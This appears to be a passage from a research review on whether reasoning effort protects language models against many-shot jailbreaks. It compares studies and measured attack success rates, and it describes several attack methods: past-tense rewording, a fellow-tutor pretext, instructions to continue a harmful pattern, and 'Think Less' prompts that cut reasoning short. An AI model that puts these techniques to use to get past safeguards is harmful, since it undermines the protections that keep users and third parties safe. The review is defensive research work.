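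The scores varied less within a trace than across traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, their average standard deviation was 0.045 across traces and 0.003 within a trace. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.105 across traces and 0.065 within one, and for two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it was roughly half as large within a trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that the trace influences whether a model refuses, so the prompt alone can't determine the decision.

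Both studies can be right, because GPT-OSS-20B's score across traces was already low. Most prompts led to the same outcome whatever the model wrote, but on a minority, the trace determined whether the model refused or complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at 32 such prompts for each of two models. In the smaller one, based on Llama 8B, the outcome often depended on the opening sentence of the trace. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead consistently to refusal and the other consistently to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

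The results of Ri and colleagues also fit an early fork of this kind, because they found little disagreement once the first 20% of a trace was in place. In their tests of defences, opening Olmo-3-7B-Think's trace with a five-word reminder to think about safety cut the model's harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder could not have had that effect if the prompt had already fixed the outcome.

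*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) offers weaker evidence that the trace matters. Its probes predicted whether two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models would give a safe final answer. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the probes' score rose from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. But the researchers trained the probes only on complete traces, which probably lowered their scores early in the trace.

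Many-shot attacks may often involve prompts that a model refuses in one trace and complies with in the next. With few shots, a model almost always refuses, and with enough shots it may almost always comply. In between, the examples push toward compliance and the safety training pushes toward refusal, so either outcome might occur. Reasoning could matter most in that middle range, even if it makes no difference to the average harmful request. However, an attack that works half the time might always succeed on half of the requests and always fail on the rest, in which case the trace would matter much less. Sampling the same many-shot prompts repeatedly would show which is true.

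### Larger models

Ri and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters and acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently, though they found the same early signal in Qwen3-32B. Boppana and colleagues give a reason to doubt that larger models deliberate more. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model settled on its answers earliest, probably because it could recall more of them without working them out.

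For many-shot attacks, tests that vary reasoning effort are the more important evidence. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, more reasoning changed the final answers of o1-mini and o1-preview under a real many-shot attack. Higher effort also made gpt-oss-120b much safer when Fu and colleagues scattered a harmful request through a long text. In both cases the model had to work something out, either a sum or the purpose of a request. A many-shot jailbreak usually ends with an openly harmful request, so the model has less to work out. It still has to decide whether the preceding examples should affect its response.

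## Whether the arithmetic results carry over to harmful requests

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the many-shot attack on harmful requests, where the clear benefit of reasoning seen in arithmetic disappeared. They took the requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that pairs forbidden questions with known jailbreaks, but left out the jailbreaks. They called this task Misuse Prompts. They put no safety policy in the context, so o1-mini and o1-preview had to rely on their training.

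The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The researchers then reworded the requests in the past tense, asking how people did something rather than how to do it. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion had reported in 2024 that models refuse such questions less often. The attack now succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more compute did not visibly lower that rate.

The attack's success rate didn't fall, as we would expect if reasoning rarely changes the outcome. This is evidence against the view that enough reasoning defeats the attack.

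### Why more compute might not have helped

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. In one of their examples, the model was asked for ways to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, and it refused in one sentence. When asked how people had plagiarised in the past, it described copying text word for word and rewording it without credit, then ended by defending academic integrity. The automatic grader marked this answer as help with illicit behaviour. The researchers saw nothing illegal in it, and a plagiarist would probably learn little from it.

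Ambiguity can mean that the grader is stricter than the developer's policy, in which case the model behaved correctly and the recorded success is an error. It can also mean that the policy doesn't settle the case, so more reasoning can't help the model apply it. According to Zaremba and colleagues, even human evaluators often disagree about such answers. Still, one printed example doesn't show how many of the past-tense successes were equally harmless.

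The choice of grader can change a result this much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that asks the same question repeatedly. Its measured success rate was 100% when the grader checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

A floor effect could also explain the flat result on Misuse Prompts, since an attack that works 4% of the time has little room to get worse. Reliably detecting a drop from 4% to 2% takes more than 1,100 answers at each level of compute, compared with about 80 for a drop from 40% to 20%. A floor effect could not explain the flat result on past-tense requests, where the success rate was high enough for a drop to be visible.

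Alternatively, reasoning may play no part in refusal. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of the reasoning trace, so extra compute might lengthen the trace without changing whether the model refuses.

These explanations make different predictions, which the table sets out.

| Test | Ambiguous policy or grader | Floor effect | Reasoning plays no part |
|---|---|---|---|
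| More compute against an attack that often works, on clearly harmful requests | Success falls | Success falls | No change |
| Experts regrade the successes using the developer's policy | Many disappear, or the experts disagree | Most remain | Most remain |
| More shots before a borderline request | Little change, since the model would answer anyway | Success rises | Success rises |

### A score that did improve with compute

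In another test in the same paper, Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 StrongREJECT questions that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. More compute did make the models more robust to these harmful requests, and the improvement was almost steady.

They measured it with a score called goodness@0.1. For each question, they tried all 35 jailbreaks and had the StrongREJECT grader score each reply for goodness, meaning harmlessness. They averaged the scores of the worst 10% of replies to each question, which is three or four replies, and then averaged over all the questions. The result describes an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks do the most damage on each question and picks one of them at random.

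Suppose 3 out of 30 jailbreaks work perfectly on a question and the other 27 fail completely. The average success rate is 10%, and goodness@0.1 is 0, because the three worst replies are all harmful. If extra reasoning stops two of the three, the average success rate falls by less than 7 percentage points, to 3.3%, while goodness@0.1 rises to 0.67.

The goodness@0.1 score can improve a great deal even if the success rate of a many-shot attack doesn't change. An attack that already fails almost every time rarely produces any of the worst replies, so it barely affects the score. The improvement has to come from jailbreaks that were working. Because the published score combines all 35 jailbreaks, it doesn't show which ones reasoning stopped.

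This result counts against the idea that reasoning plays no part in refusal, and fits better with a floor effect or with ambiguity. The researchers had checked that the questions broke OpenAI's policies. A jailbreak that puts a question into a story or a code leaves the harmful question intact, whereas rewriting it in the past tense changes what it asks.

In a third test, the automated attacker from the arithmetic experiments could rephrase each harmful request in any way, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. One original request included a question about how to keep searches about suicide plans private. The attacker turned it into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. The grader compared the model's reply with the original request, not with the harmless-looking one the model had received. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this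 mismatch, which is surely correct for this example.

### Attacks by people

OpenAI also had 40 testers attack o1-preview at five levels of compute. Expert human judges decided what broke OpenAI's policies, which avoids much of the trouble with automatic grading. The testers tried to elicit erotic, illicit, extremist or self-harm content and did not know which level they were facing. They searched until they had 20 working prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked on the other levels.

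| Requested level of compute | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Reasoning seems to have helped, though far less than with arithmetic. Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed, and each average comes from only 20 successes. The last row probably overstates the benefit of compute a little, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had worked at higher levels, and the highest on prompts that had worked at lower ones. However, any two levels shared 60 of their 80 prompts, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 36% to 19%.

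Even at the highest level of compute, testers still jailbroke the model after about 23 attempts on average. People wrote and revised these attacks by hand, so we can infer little from them about how adding shots interacts with compute.

### Refusals at a fixed reasoning length

Wu and colleagues found the same split between clear rules and harmful requests in open models. They held reasoning traces to a token budget using budget forcing, a method Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025. At the cut-off, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". This can interrupt a model in the middle of its reasoning, and a large budget can make it continue after it would have finished. A model that chooses its own length might therefore behave differently at the same token count.

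QwQ-32B became much better at ignoring hidden instructions as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, but the models' refusal rates on harmful requests changed very little over the same range. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70% at every budget. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, which has 45 categories, including personal insults and malware, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

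A floor effect can't explain this, because Qwen3-8B was complying with about three requests in ten and had plenty of room to improve. Wu and colleagues, like OpenAI, suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous. That is plausible for part of the benchmark, since developers may disagree about whether a model should write an insult, but it is less convincing for malware.

The two tests also differed in ways unrelated to ambiguity. The prompt in the hidden-instruction test told the model not to follow those instructions, whereas in the harmful-request test the model had to recall its rules from training. The basic requests were also undisguised, so reasoning had little to uncover, and 100 tokens may already be enough to decide on one. The flat line doesn't show how the models would have behaved with no reasoning.

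Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning traces for harmful content and found that robustness to harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40% as the reasoning budget grew. This matters wherever an attacker can read the traces.

### Reasoning that leads to fewer refusals

Reasoning could affect a model's answers without changing its refusal rate, by leading it to refuse some requests and answer others. In *PowerBench* (2026), reasoning made models more likely to answer overall. The study gave eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 control requests. It compared responses without reasoning to responses at two levels of reasoning effort.

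The odds of a refusal fell to 0.31 times their value without reasoning at the lower reasoning level, and to 0.21 times at the higher one. A model that refused a request half the time without reasoning would then refuse it about 24% and 17% of the time. The odds ratios are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of 0.11 to 0.88 and 0.08 to 0.54. Whether the change made the models less safe depends on how many of the refusals were justified.

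Ambiguity seems to explain these results better. When a request has several readings, a model can reason about which one is meant and may settle on a harmless one. The results are hard to explain if reasoning plays no part.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They interfered with the internal signal for refusal in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. This turned a refusal into compliance in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning trace and in 70% when they removed it, so the trace was evidently helping to maintain the refusal.

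It could also do the opposite. The same interference reversed 94% of refusals when the model wrote a new trace under it. The new trace alone preserved 48% of that effect after the researchers stopped interfering. An ordinary attacker can't interfere with a model's internals this way, but a many-shot prompt might have a similar effect if its examples shape what the model writes in its trace.

### Claude with and without extended thinking

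Commercial models that can switch reasoning on and off allow a fairly clean comparison because the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports results in standard mode and in extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer. Anthropic tested the models on plain requests that clearly violated its usage policy, and on jailbreaks for StrongREJECT questions written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training.

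The table gives the share of StrongREJECT questions on which at least one jailbreak worked, and the share of plain requests that got a harmful reply.

| Model | Jailbreaks, standard | Jailbreaks, extended | Plain requests, standard | Plain requests, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.0% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

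Extended thinking cut the jailbreak rate by two thirds or more on every model. Like goodness@0.1, the jailbreak rate focuses on the attacks that work best against each question. The average success of the three best jailbreaks, a less extreme measure, also fell, from 7.1% to 1.2% for Opus 4 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for Sonnet 4.

Results on the plain requests improved even though the error rate was already near zero. Anthropic could detect the improvement because it used tens of thousands of prompts per model. The models did not simply refuse more of everything. Sonnet 4 refused 0.43% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects in standard mode and 0.03% with extended thinking. Ri and colleagues found that thinking reduced one kind of error but increased the other in smaller open models, though they used a harder test made up of harmless prompts that looked risky.

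Most of the remaining harmful replies came from missing a subtle bad intention in the request, which reasoning ought to help detect. Fu and colleagues saw a related pattern in gpt-oss-120b, which at low effort generally gave fewer safe answers as the harmful purpose became harder to piece together.

The many-shot result in the system card is much less encouraging. On a test from the 2024 research, Claude Opus 4 acted on about 25% of requests for harmful advice. Anthropic says the rate was almost exactly the same for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for Claude Opus 3, which had no extended thinking mode. It doesn't give separate many-shot figures with thinking on and off. If the newer models had thinking on, reasoning did little against the attack, but if it was off, the test didn't measure the effect of reasoning and shows only that other changes since Claude Opus 3 hadn't helped.

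### When the two companies tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that in one jailbreak scenario Claude did better with reasoning disabled.

In that scenario, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer, while the user tried to persuade it to reveal it. The request was not harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking beat Claude Opus 4 with thinking by a wide margin, though some of that gap may reflect the difference between the models rather than the thinking. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did very well, and its non-reasoning models did worse.

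The tutor test is evidence that unclear policies don't explain all of reasoning's failures, since the rule was simple and was in the prompt. But the attacker could offer a reason for an exception. In the most effective prompt, which fooled all but one of the models, the attacker calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching. A model that thinks harder about such a claim may find it more reasonable, whereas sums with the answer 42 include no reason for an exception.

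OpenAI also ran a newer version of the StrongREJECT test, with 60 questions and about 20 variations of each. The two Claude 4 models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on goodness@0.1, but after checking many replies by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors. In one case, a user asked how to turn away tenants with children or disabilities without revealing the reason. The grader passed Sonnet 4's outright refusal but failed Opus 4's reply, which redirected the user to lawful screening criteria that apply equally to everyone.

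The Claude 4 models were most vulnerable to requests in the past tense, though the example replies differ in how harmful they are. Asked about past tactics for promoting racism, the models listed segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much as a history textbook would. But when asked how restaurant owners had once deceived health inspectors, o4-mini described how to fake a year of records in enough detail to help someone who wanted to do it. Ambiguity between history and instruction therefore doesn't excuse every past-tense success. OpenAI found o3 noticeably more resistant to this rewording, so it is possible for a model to distinguish the two.

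In OpenAI's tests, which usually had reasoning switched on, prompts with heavy many-shot content mostly failed against the Claude 4 models. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 25% figure. Reasoning might explain the difference, but so might the number of shots, the format or the choice of requests.

### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Recent models differ greatly in how well they resist the attack. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) used a 256-shot attack as a baseline and tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench. The table gives the average success rate across the two sets.

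| Model | Success with 256 shots |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

The first five models in the table can all reason before they answer, yet the attack's success rate against them ranges from 0% to 68.5%. GPT-4o, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace, resisted as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ability to reason is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting 256 shots. Differences in training, or in filters around the model, could easily matter more.

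Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the high success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because AdvBench's requests are blatantly harmful and the graders largely agreed. Two graders put the success rate at 64% and 68% on AdvBench, and a third put it at 71% on HarmBench. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 54%, 50% and 36%.

He and Li's baseline figures don't separate levels of reasoning effort, so they can't show whether more thinking would have lowered these rates. But they show that the attack often works on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests that plainly call for a refusal, so a test on these models could detect a drop in the success rate if reasoning protects them. Such a drop was harder to detect when OpenAI tested the effect of compute on harmful requests, because the attack almost never worked or it was unclear what counted as success.

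## Whether text between the examples and the answer breaks the pattern

A lower success rate at higher effort would not show that the reasoning itself stopped the attack, because a reasoning trace also puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the attacker's examples and the answer. If the model is less likely to copy examples that are farther from its answer, any text in between might protect it, even nonsense. Zaremba and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their browsing test, where later messages may have weakened a hidden instruction.

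If the distance between the examples and the answer matters, protection should depend on the length of the trace and should appear for both sums and harmful requests. If the content of the trace matters, a long trace that endorses the examples could be worse than no trace.

### Learning a rule with and without reasoning

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. Each problem requires the model to learn a rule from examples. In one dataset, each example pairs a list of numbers with a shorter list, and the rule is to keep everything after the first zero. The models saw the same examples in two conditions: answering straight away, or writing out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought, or CoT, prompting).

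Direct answers were correct more often than answers given after reasoning, by 5.1 percentage points on average, or 20% in relative terms. The relative advantage was 42% on puzzles made of symbols and 10% on language tasks. Two more elaborate ways of prompting the models to reason did even worse.

On these tasks the model is supposed to learn from the examples, while in a many-shot attack the defender wants to prevent that. Text between the examples and the answer that hurts performance on these tasks might therefore protect against an attack. But the tasks are harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse, and applying the results to jailbreaks is an inference.

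On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened between 3 and 15 examples. This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning flattens the curve. If reasoning always spoiled a fifth of the correct answers, the gap would be 4 points when direct accuracy was 20% and 8 points when it was 40%, while both curves kept rising. In the earlier formula, success = (1 − q) · p, this means q doesn't depend on the number of shots. Fifteen examples are too few to distinguish this from a curve that is flattening.

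### Sonnets and countdowns

To separate the effect of distance from that of content, Zheng and colleagues had six models produce filler before they answered. The models either recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, compared with 150 to 500 for typical reasoning.

Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, so distance alone can weaken learning from examples. The exception was COGS, a language dataset on which models often refused to count down from the larger numbers.

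On COGS and on MiniARC, a set of small grid puzzles, the models did better after filler than after real reasoning, even when the filler was longer. The reasoning must therefore have done some harm beyond separating the examples from the answer. In another test, the researchers removed any final answer from each model's reasoning and moved the reasoning in front of the examples. Accuracy was then well above that of ordinary reasoning but still below that of direct answers.

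The additional harm seems to come from the models' difficulty in putting the rule into words, since they were worse at working out a rule from examples than at applying one they had been given. That difficulty probably doesn't arise in a many-shot attack, where the rule is as simple as "answer 42" or "comply". In OpenAI's 22-shot trace, the model described the pattern at once. The effect of distance might still apply, but these filler tests used ten examples or fewer, not hundreds.

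There is also reason to doubt that distance protects a model much. When OpenAI ran the many-shot attack on requests in the past tense, its success rate did not visibly fall as longer reasoning put more text before the answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that, in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model, attacks on StrongREJECT questions succeeded least often with reasoning off, and more often as the maximum trace rose from a handful of tokens to 1,024. These were not many-shot attacks, so the models may not have been copying a pattern that extra text could weaken.

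Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed strings of dots as filler between a question and its answer and measured how this changed a model's attention, meaning how heavily it draws on each earlier token. In one layer of DeepSeek V3, the question's share of attention fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, while the system prompt and examples together received roughly 70% to 90% with or without filler. If the same happened in a many-shot attack, filler would reduce attention to the final request and leave the attacker's examples about as influential as before. However, the study's prompts had only five examples, and those examples also contained filler.

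### Copying that survives the reasoning

Models in the study by Zheng and colleagues sometimes reasoned badly and still gave the right answer. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, they worked out the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but 16.7% of the answers they gave after reasoning were correct. In one example from the number-list task, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a program that would have returned the wrong list, then gave the correct list as its answer.

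The researchers conclude that the process behind direct answers keeps running while the model writes out its reasoning. They looked at correct answers where either the model's written rule or its direct answer was right, but not both. The direct answer was the right one 7.5 times as often as the written rule on the number lists, and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN.

In a many-shot attack, the equivalent would be a trace that rejects the examples followed by the answer the attacker wanted. The earlier formula left this out, but an extra term can represent it:

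success = (1 − q) · p + q · r

Here r is the chance that the model copies the pattern even though its reasoning rejected it. If added shots raise r from zero to 10% while q stays at 0.95 and p is close to 100%, the attack's success rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. The success rate might therefore not stay low even if the reasoning rejects the examples equally reliably at every length.

There is some evidence that adding examples increases their influence even when a model reasons. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that, under chain-of-thought prompting, models given enough examples based their decisions less on their training and more on the prompt.

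Zheng and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length. The table compares their accuracy with that of two models that answered directly. RAVEN is a set of abstract pattern puzzles.

| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
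| o1-mini, reasoning | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 learned from the examples about as well as DeepSeek-V3. On MiniARC, o1-mini, one of the two models in OpenAI's arithmetic tests, had the highest score in the table, though it did poorly elsewhere. The models differ in size and training, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning. But they give little reason to expect that higher effort will stop in-context learning. A reasoning model may learn the attacker's pattern, and its safety then depends on whether it follows it.

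### One refusal after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes the attacker's pattern as building up through implicit optimisation, in which each harmful example changes the model's internal state much as a small training step on that example would.

The researchers placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal representation at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the representation moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones, and had crossed over completely after 16 examples. The attack on Qwen still usually failed with 32 examples, so crossing over wasn't enough to make the model comply.

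In simplified form, their theory gives the total shift as:

shift ≈ −(η / N) · (sum of the gradient effects of N examples)

The formula divides by the number of examples, so it describes an average. With a fixed step size η, 200 similar examples would move the representation no further than 20. The step size would have to grow with the number of examples to explain why the attack keeps getting stronger. The researchers acknowledge that the theory is an approximation, and their measurements are better evidence of the drift than the formula.

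The defence adds an exchange in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. Its effect depends heavily on its position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests with no defence (the paper gives the number of shots as 32 in one place and 64 in another). The rate fell to 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attacker's examples, and 4.2% with it after the attacker's final request. Anil and colleagues also saw a weak effect when they put 20 refusals before their attack.

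A reasoning trace also comes after the final request, so these results suggest that a short passage there can outweigh dozens of earlier examples. The researchers didn't try a neutral exchange in the same place, so the passage may not have to be a refusal. Any exchange there might distract the model from the request. But the defended Llama model still solved 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% without the defense, so it could evidently find the real question. It refused 9.2% of harmless but risky-looking prompts, up from 9.0%.

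If the refusal itself makes this defence work, higher effort should help when it leads the model to restate its rules shortly before answering. The number of shots might then matter little, since the defence held from 32 to 256 shots. But a trace that repeats the attacker's reasoning near the end would act like another harmful example in the most influential position.

### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

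Liu and colleagues changed only how the prompt presented the harmful text. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, then asked unrelated, mostly innocent questions and counted misaligned answers, as Afonin and colleagues had done. When the advice appeared as an assistant's replies, with a space for the next one, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after financial advice and 32.3% after sports advice. When it appeared as document excerpts, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%.

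The researchers then tried other presentations with one set of financial advice.

| Presentation of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Document excerpts | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log, plus an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
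| Document excerpts, plus the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had no effect when a label told the model not to imitate the answers. The instruction to continue was very effective with harmful text, but when the researchers replaced the harmful advice with safe advice of the same length, they found no misaligned answers.

They also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the advice. When instructed to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice was in its own earlier turns, but 1.0% if the same advice came from an external tool. For Gemini, the figures were 52.4% and 44.8%. Without the instruction, neither model exceeded 5% in this test, even when the advice appeared in its own turns.

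A plain many-shot jailbreak puts the harmful text in the assistant's turns and usually gives no explicit instruction to continue. However, its last request resembles the earlier ones, which may be a strong enough cue to continue the pattern. The arithmetic attack is closer to the document condition, since tags mark the examples as text to ignore. This may partly explain why reasoning worked so well there.

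On this account, higher effort helps if it makes the model more likely to treat the examples as evidence about the attacker rather than as its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues got a similar effect with a system message that described the harmful text as untrusted evidence. It cut misaligned answers from around 50% to zero, even when the user's message told the model to continue the pattern. A reasoning model might conclude without such a message that the text is untrusted, and this would not necessarily be harder with 500 examples than with 50. But it might also find reasons to continue the pattern, as Gemini 3 Pro did in one of the traces that Afonin and colleagues describe.

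More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of misaligned answers fell from about 40% with two to eight examples of financial advice to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Longer prompts may have made the pattern easier to recognise as bad, but the researchers used only one set of examples, so the particular examples they added could also have had an effect. The outcome can differ for harmful requests, as He and Li's 256-shot attack often worked on the same model.

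### The missing control

A many-shot test with filler in place of the reasoning trace would help separate these explanations. For each attack, a researcher would let the model reason, count the tokens in its trace, and then have the model answer the same prompt after filler of that length. In a third condition, the model would answer immediately. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Filler adds distance between the examples and the answer, but a model can also use the extra tokens for hidden computation. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. On their tasks, filler before the question brought no gain, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question. A many-shot test should therefore try filler both before and after the final request. The table gives the expected change in attack success compared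 with an immediate answer.

| Why reasoning protects the model | Filler after the request | Filler before the request |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the examples | Falls about as much as with reasoning | Falls about as much as with reasoning |
| Extra computation | Falls, perhaps by less than with reasoning | Little change |
| Content of the reasoning | Little change | Little change |

It would be best to test sums first, because filler may also weaken refusal of harmful requests. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that an internal signal associated with refusal in Qwen3-14B shrank as unrelated reasoning grew longer. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, unrelated text in the prompt made some Llama models less safe, but Fu and colleagues found that it hardly changed how most of the newer models they tested handled openly harmful requests. Adding a condition with filler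 but no harmful examples would measure the effect on refusal directly. Without that condition, weaker copying and weaker refusal could cancel out, and the filler would appear to have no effect.

Researchers also have to make sure that models in the immediate-answer condition don't reason before answering. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, and the models answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study gained 2.7 points from reasoning when compared with requested direct answers, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so a researcher would need to use an open model and insert the filler directly into its trace.

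A variation could test how much of the trace matters by keeping the first fifth and replacing the rest with filler. Ri and colleagues found that, for other prompts, the outcome was mostly settled after the first fifth of the trace. If the same is true of many-shot attacks, the success rate should stay nearly the same.

The test would have to cover several attack lengths, perhaps 32, 128 and 512 shots, because filler and reasoning might look equally protective at one length and not at another. If adding shots raised the attack's success rate again after filler but not after reasoning, the content of the trace would be breaking the pattern. If adding shots raised it in both conditions, reasoning would at best increase the number of shots the attack needs within that range.

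## Whether the effort setting controls how much a model thinks

Reasoning can protect a model from a many-shot attack only if the model reasons about the right question. A developer can request high effort, but the attacker's text in the prompt can also affect how long the model thinks and what it thinks about. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Zaremba and colleagues acknowledged that their control over the models' use of compute "is not perfect". An attacker could sometimes get a model to skip its reasoning or waste it.

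### Attacks that cut the reasoning short

Because the o1 models were easier to attack when they had little compute, an attacker has a reason to shorten their reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with an attack called "Think Less". Each prompt contained 64 shots and also pushed the model to reason only briefly. An ordinary many-shot attack with 64 shots was already enough to work at low compute. Human testers found the prompt by probing the models. The researchers compared it with ordinary 64-shot prompts on a range of tasks, at each requested level of effort.

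Think Less succeeded more often than the ordinary attack. It was very effective against o1-mini but much less effective against o1-preview. The researchers put a yellow border around each plot in which Think Less's success rate was more than 25 percentage points higher than the ordinary attack's at any effort level, and a navy border around the others. The borders are a coarse measure, since a plot with a 26-point gap at one level gets the same colour as a plot with an 80-point gap at every level.

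Zaremba and colleagues also compared how much the models reasoned with and without the Think Less attack. Reasoning fell much more in o1-mini, which was also easier to attack, than in o1-preview. This fits the idea that Think Less works by shortening the reasoning. But two models are weak evidence, and the extra text may also have made the models more willing to copy the examples. A cleaner test would compare Think Less at high effort with an ordinary attack at a lower effort that produces traces of the same length. If both succeeded equally often, the shorter reasoning would account for the whole effect. Zaremba and colleagues add that a different prompt might work on o1-preview too.

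Most of the researchers' other attacks did not shorten the reasoning. If they had, a developer might not have been able to make a model under attack reason more. The attack with size-limited input vectors lengthened the reasoning. In one trace from that attack, the model tries to decipher the garbled text in the marked span, then answers 86 × 72 correctly.

In newer models, the prompt's influence on thinking is a documented feature. Anthropic's developer guide explains how to make Claude think more or less often by adding a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message. A developer might do this to save time on routine steps, but anyone who writes the user's message can do it too. According to the guide, Claude always thinks at the two highest effort levels, so an attacker should find it harder to switch off reasoning at those levels. Anthropic also inserts the effort level into the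 prompt, so the model receives it along with the attacker's text.

Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor could flag shortened reasoning by its unusually low use of compute. But the monitor would need a baseline for each kind of request. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, so a missing reasoning trace before a two-digit sum would be normal.

### Reasoning that runs long without helping

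A model can also use far more compute than a task of that difficulty usually takes, apparently because it is stuck in an unproductive loop. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping", slang for distracting someone with an irresistible puzzle. At every requested effort level except the lowest, they found that attacks succeeded more often, on average, against the 5% of answers that used the most compute than against answers that used the median amount.

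An attacker may be able to cause this deliberately. In some runs, OpenAI's automated attacker distracted the model with other work, and the model sometimes used an abnormally large amount of compute. The researchers gave the models more compute without teaching them to use it wisely, and they suggest such teaching as a promising way to improve robustness.

Long prompts can cause the problem without any attacker. *Oolong* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which models classify and count items spread through a long text. In its synthetic half, nearly every line matters. When those inputs were 256,000 tokens long, a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window, the model gave no answer to 64% of the questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning.

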